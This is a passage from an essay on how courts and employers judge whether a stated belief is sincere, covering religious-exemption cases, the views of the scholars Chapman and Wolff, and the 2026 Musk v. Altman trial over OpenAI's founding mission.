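Judges sometimes have to decide what a person really believes, because some legal rights depend on it. A pacifist may be able to avoid military service, a prisoner may get kosher meals, and an employee may get a holy day off, but usually only if they sincerely hold the belief behind the request.

Many people would like these exemptions without holding the belief, and granting them often burdens someone else. If a man avoids the draft by pretending to be a pacifist, the army sends another man in his place. The legal scholar Wolff (2021), in *True Believers?*, mentions a sex club in Amsterdam whose managers invented the Monastic Order of the Sisters of Walburga at a time when Dutch police could not search a place of worship during a service.

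### Whether a belief is true and whether someone holds it

The leading American case is *United States v. Ballard* (1944). The Ballards led a new religious movement, claimed they could cure illness and made a great deal of money from people who wanted healing. The government prosecuted them for mail fraud. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the claims were true and decide only whether the defendants honestly believed them, and the jury convicted.

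An appeals court held that the government should also have had to prove the claims false. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Constitution doesn't let a court decide whether a religious belief is true. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," Justice Douglas wrote. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, points out that the Court never directly said that a jury may decide whether a belief is sincere. But its ruling strongly implied this, and American courts have assumed it since. The Ballards eventually escaped punishment on unrelated grounds, because the trial court had kept women out of the grand jury pool.

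Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented, thought courts should leave sincerity alone as well. He gave three reasons:

1. The best evidence that someone lied about an event is that it never happened. A jury that may not ask whether a belief is true loses its best means of telling whether anyone believes it.
2. People who have never had a religious experience are unlikely to believe those who say they have.
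3. Believers often have doubts, and it is unclear how much doubt turns a preacher into a fraud.

Chapman answers the third objection by noting that the jury had to find that the Ballards knew their claims were false, so a crisis of faith would not have been enough to convict them. He answers the second by observing that most people have friends or relatives whose sincere beliefs they find incredible. Jackson saw "nothing but humbug" in the Ballards' teachings, but he noticed that this might bias him against them.

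The first objection, that implausible claims are more likely to be insincere, is the hardest to answer, and Chapman largely accepts it. He would still forbid judges and juries to reason this way about religion, because people would lose their cases for holding unfamiliar beliefs. Judges and juries would have to rely on other evidence, such as a letter in which a healer laughs at his followers.

This ban protects religious minorities, and there is no similar reason to extend it to companies. If a soft drinks company announced that it existed to improve children's teeth, the claim's implausibility would be a good reason to doubt that its managers believed it. But a false claim is weaker evidence of dishonesty if it was easy to believe. Chapman gives the example of a home seller who says he thought the deck was sound before it collapsed. Most people assume that a deck will hold them unless they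 have seen signs of rot, so an observer would need to know whether the seller had seen any.

### Four grounds for doubt

American employers often have to judge sincerity before any court does. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination, advises them to assume that a request for a religious exemption is sincere unless they have an objective reason to doubt it. It lists four kinds of reason, none of them decisive. The employee may have behaved in a way markedly inconsistent with the belief. The exemption may be one that people are likely to want for secular reasons. The timing may be suspicious, for instance if the employee has already asked for the same thing on other grounds. Or the employer may have some other reason to think the request isn't religious.

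Suppose Daniel, who runs a machine at the filter company, asks for Saturdays off because his religion forbids work on the Sabbath.

| Ground for doubt | What the company knows | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent conduct | Daniel worked eleven Saturdays last year without objecting | He had drifted away from his religion, and returned to it when his father died in April |
| A benefit people want anyway | Almost everyone at the factory would like Saturdays off | So would Daniel, but he would ask even if he preferred to work |
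| Suspicious timing | In March he asked for Saturdays off to coach a football team, and the company refused. He gave the religious reason in May | His father died between the two requests |
| Other reasons | A colleague saw him repairing a car for money on a Saturday in June | He needed the money, gave in and was ashamed of it |

Daniel fails on all four grounds, but he may still be sincere. The company's suspicions are also less independent than they look, because his return to religion in April would explain both the eleven Saturdays and the timing. A lie would explain them just as well, so the company needs evidence that would be different if he were lying. It could ask whether he has attended services since April, and whether he told anyone about his return to religion before he needed a reason to give his manager.

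The company could also offer to swap his Saturday shifts for Sunday ones, which are just as unpopular. Someone who only wanted free weekends would gain little from the swap. But someone who only wanted to coach football on Saturdays would accept it gladly, so the company has to consider which secular motive it is trying to rule out. Governments use the same idea when they require conscientious objectors to do other public service. This doesn't work for everyone, however. Wolff describes a Swedish objector who refused the alternative service too, because doing it would have meant accepting that the state could draft him.

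The car repair is the most awkward fact for Daniel. Wolff suggests that, without other evidence, lapses shouldn't count for much unless they are fairly regular, because most believers sometimes fail to live up to their religion. An American appeals court took a similar view in *Reed v. Faulkner* (1988), a case about a prisoner, when it said a man isn't insincere just because he "does not adhere steadfastly to every tenet of his faith". If Daniel repaired cars every Saturday, shame would be a much poorer explanation.

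Conduct that seems to contradict a stated belief doesn't always show that the belief is insincere. Wolff mentions a Jehovah's Witness who objected to military service and whom the authorities considered insincere partly because he had repeatedly beaten his wife. But his religious objection was to war between nations, and a man who is violent at home can sincerely hold that objection. People also sometimes act against their beliefs because someone forces them to. One American school board argued that an employee's beliefs were insincere because he had not followed certain practices, but the board's own policy had forbidden him to follow them.

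The timing of a stated reason can also mislead. Wolff describes a British civil servant who didn't want to help a gay couple adopt. He first gave a neutral reason, and gave a religious one only after his employer had rejected the first. He said he had been afraid of how people would react to the real reason. That may be true, but he would have said the same if he had been looking for a second excuse.

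The Supreme Court faced a similar sequence in *Witmer v. United States* (1955). Witmer first asked for a draft exemption to work on his father's farm, and promised to grow more food for the war effort. He also said he was a conscientious objector. When the draft board turned him down, he claimed to be a minister and said he couldn't serve even as a noncombatant, because a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them. The Court upheld the refusal because his promise to grow food for the war effort was inconsistent with that objection. Chapman calls it a close case, and thinks the board could also have reasonably believed him.

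### American and European approaches

Chapman thinks courts should investigate religious sincerity as they would any other state of mind, using the ordinary rules of evidence. A claimant normally has to show that they are more likely than not sincere. Some scholars want the other side to prove insincerity instead, but Chapman replies that this would let more false claims succeed. His one exception to the ordinary rules is the ban on inferring insincerity from the implausibility of a belief.

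Wolff studied the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. He defines an insincere claimant as one whose only motive is something other than practising the belief. Such a claimant may have invented a religion, may pretend to follow a real one, or may follow a real one but pretend that it requires something. The table compares what each scholar would let a court treat as evidence of insincerity.

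| Evidence | Chapman | Wolff |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own conduct or words don't fit the belief | Yes, and often the most powerful kind | Yes, if there is no reasonable explanation |
| The claimant knows very little about the religion | Yes, like other relevant evidence | Yes, but many sincere believers know little doctrine |
| The religion is an obvious joke | The claim fails mainly because a parody isn't a religion | Yes |
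| The belief is implausible | No | No |
| Fellow believers disagree | Only in support of other evidence | No |

Wolff and Chapman both reject implausibility as a test of sincerity, but Wolff would let courts first ask whether a claim has a minimally plausible connection with the claimant's religion. Suppose a Catholic says that his religion requires him to turn ten cartwheels every two hours, and wants his employer to set aside a room. Wolff thinks a judge may find no such connection with Catholicism and dismiss the claim without deciding whether the man is sincere, which he may well be. Chapman would not let a court decide what somebody's religion requires.

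They disagree most clearly about fellow believers. Wolff imagines a Muslim woman who thinks she must wear a cardboard box in public because even a burqa shows the shape of her body. Perhaps no other Muslim agrees with her, but eccentric people can be just as sincere as conventional ones. Wolff seems to be right, because someone inventing a religious duty to get a benefit would usually do better to choose a well-known one, which is easier to defend. A faker who didn't know the religion might choose an odd duty by mistake, but then his ignorance would be better evidence of insincerity than the oddness of the duty.

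*Kosteski v. Macedonia* (2006) shows the kinds of evidence Wolff accepts. Kosteski missed work on a Muslim holiday, which Muslims in Macedonia were entitled to take off. He couldn't describe the basic beliefs of Islam, had celebrated Christian holidays during the same period, and largely refused to give evidence that he was a Muslim. The European Court found that fining him had not violated his religious freedom. The Court usually expects governments to have solid evidence before they doubt a person's beliefs, but it lets them ask for proof when someone wants a privilege at work or an exemption from military service.

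In another case, members of the Russian Orthodox Church asked the state to cancel their taxpayer numbers, which they considered a mark of the Antichrist. The Court saw no sign of insincerity. Wolff thinks the best reason to believe them was that cancelling the numbers would have brought them only extra paperwork.

Neither scholar requires the belief to be a claimant's only motive. Wolff gives the example of a man who grows a beard because his religion demands it and because it makes him look handsome. Chapman discusses the Green family, who own the craft store chain Hobby Lobby and went to court to avoid paying for certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. He argues that their sincere religious objection would be enough even if they also enjoyed the publicity and disliked President Obama.

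Courts therefore ask only whether a person holds a belief, which is a lower standard than many value claims set. The claim on the filter box, for example, implies that the stated value comes first.

When the claimant is an organisation, Chapman would use its bylaws to determine whose beliefs count. If enough of the officers who can set its policy sincerely hold the belief, the court should conclude that the organisation does too. The court could therefore find the filter company sincere even if its press officer was cynical, but not if most of its directors were.

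### Judging plausibility anyway

American trial judges often don't follow the distinction in *Ballard*, according to Mohammadi's *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners*. Mohammadi examined dozens of federal cases and found that judges frequently asked what Islam requires and tended to reject requests that Islamic teaching didn't support.

One prisoner wanted to shower on Fridays before the weekly prayer. A Muslim chaplain said a Thursday shower was religiously acceptable, and the court ruled that it was enough "under Islamic law". Another prisoner believed the Qur'an did not allow Muslims to eat food prepared by non-Muslims, but the court gave significant weight to a Muslim scholar who said it did. The chaplain and the scholar may have been right about Islam, but the prisoners could still have sincerely disagreed with them.

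Experts sometimes help prisoners too. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed a Muslim prisoner to grow a half-inch beard. It said he didn't need other Muslims to agree with him, but also cited a group of Islamic law scholars to show that his belief was common. Some judges do keep to the rule. When one prison offered an imam's opinion that a prisoner would suffer no religious harm from missing daily group prayers, the court treated it as irrelevant.

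Mohammadi chose Muslim prisoners partly because Islam has a large body of written law that judges can easily consult, so judges may consult doctrine less often in cases involving other religions. The sample also includes only cases that prisons had refused to settle by granting the request. The cases show that trial judges slip into judging doctrine, but not how often this happens across American courts.

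Mohammadi proposes that courts admit what they are doing and ask openly whether a person of the claimant's religion could plausibly need the exemption. This would make rulings easier to predict and criticise. But it would count against a prisoner who had honestly misunderstood his religion or worked out an unusual version of it, and the sincerity test is supposed to protect such people.

### Musk v. Altman

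A court case about a company's professed purpose can reveal evidence that outsiders would otherwise never see. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit and gave it money. He later sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's founding mission to be an altruistic steward of AI and turning to moneymaking behind his back (Fortune, 2026).

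Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI had to hand over before the trial. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) quotes several entries from 2017, when the founders were arguing about OpenAI's future. Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had met Musk and assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman considered whether they could say they were committed to this, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company that also commits itself to social goals. He added that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial.

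The entry about the billion dollars shows that Brockman was thinking about getting rich, but not that he had stopped caring about the mission, since people with mixed motives also wonder how much they will earn. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

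The entries about honesty are more damaging, because they concern what Brockman thought he could truthfully say. Someone who has deceived himself about his plans doesn't usually write that his account of them would be a lie. But the entry about lying is conditional, and The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* omits the "if" when it reports that he "called the nonprofit mission 'a lie'". Brockman was also writing about OpenAI's legal form. A founder could mislead a donor about remaining a nonprofit and still believe that a for-profit company would do more good.

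In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk had quoted the journal selectively and that the entries tell a very different story in context. It compared a line in Musk's court filing, which said he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", with a longer record of his 2017 remarks, in which he talked about changing it into a b-corp or an ordinary corporation. OpenAI said Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control and was now suing to hold back a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. Its lawyers also argued that his donations were unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

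If Musk himself proposed a for-profit company, it is harder for him to claim that the change betrayed him. Even if he wanted to damage a competitor, that wouldn't show whether Altman and Brockman kept their promises. His request that the money go to OpenAI's charitable arm is weak evidence that his motives were unselfish, because a huge judgment against OpenAI would have helped its competitors whoever received the money.

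On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not rule on the accusations. The judge accepted their verdict and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

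Musk was right that the court hadn't decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither supports his accusation nor clears them. He announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but that court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if he won an appeal about the time limit, a trial would still be needed to decide whether they betrayed the mission.

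### Borrowing from the courts

Some of these methods work just as well outside court, such as asking people to explain conduct that doesn't fit their stated values, then checking the explanation against the rest of their history.

The UN refugee agency advises officials who interview asylum seekers not to rely on quizzes about doctrine, because a fake convert can memorise the Ten Commandments and a sincere believer may not know them. Wolff reports that the agency recommends open questions about what led people to convert and how conversion has changed their lives. The city's engineers would likewise learn little by asking a filter manager to recite the company's values, and more by asking about a decision that those values changed.

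Chapman warns about "suspicion creep", in which a judge who privately doubts a claimant's sincerity, but doesn't have to rule on it, may become harsher on some other part of the claim. A city councillor would make a similar mistake by trusting an independent filter test less because of the managers' greed. Chapman advises investigating such a suspicion openly or keeping it out of the rest of the decision.

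Other methods depend on a court's powers. Brockman's journal became public because a court could make OpenAI produce it. A journalist or customer usually sees only what a company chooses to publish or a critic chooses to leak. In a lawsuit, each side can look for the passages that the other left out. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from not having found an incriminating email, since nobody had to search for one.

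Cross-examination is also hard to reproduce outside court. A witness has to answer questions under oath from an opponent who has read the documents and can ask again. A chief executive giving an interview can change the subject, and she commits no crime if she lies. Chapman notes that courts value live testimony partly because they think it is easier to judge credibility in person. Judging credibility in person is the least useful court habit to copy elsewhere, because the investors who watched student pitches often mistook skilful speaking for passion.

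Courts also exclude some evidence that an ordinary observer can use. The Next Web reports that Musk texted Brockman about settling two days before the trial. When Brockman suggested dropping claims, Musk threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". The jury wasn't allowed to see the exchange. American courts generally keep settlement talks out of evidence so that people can negotiate freely. Someone judging Musk's motives has no reason to ignore the texts, though an angry message sent so close to the trial doesn't show why he sued.
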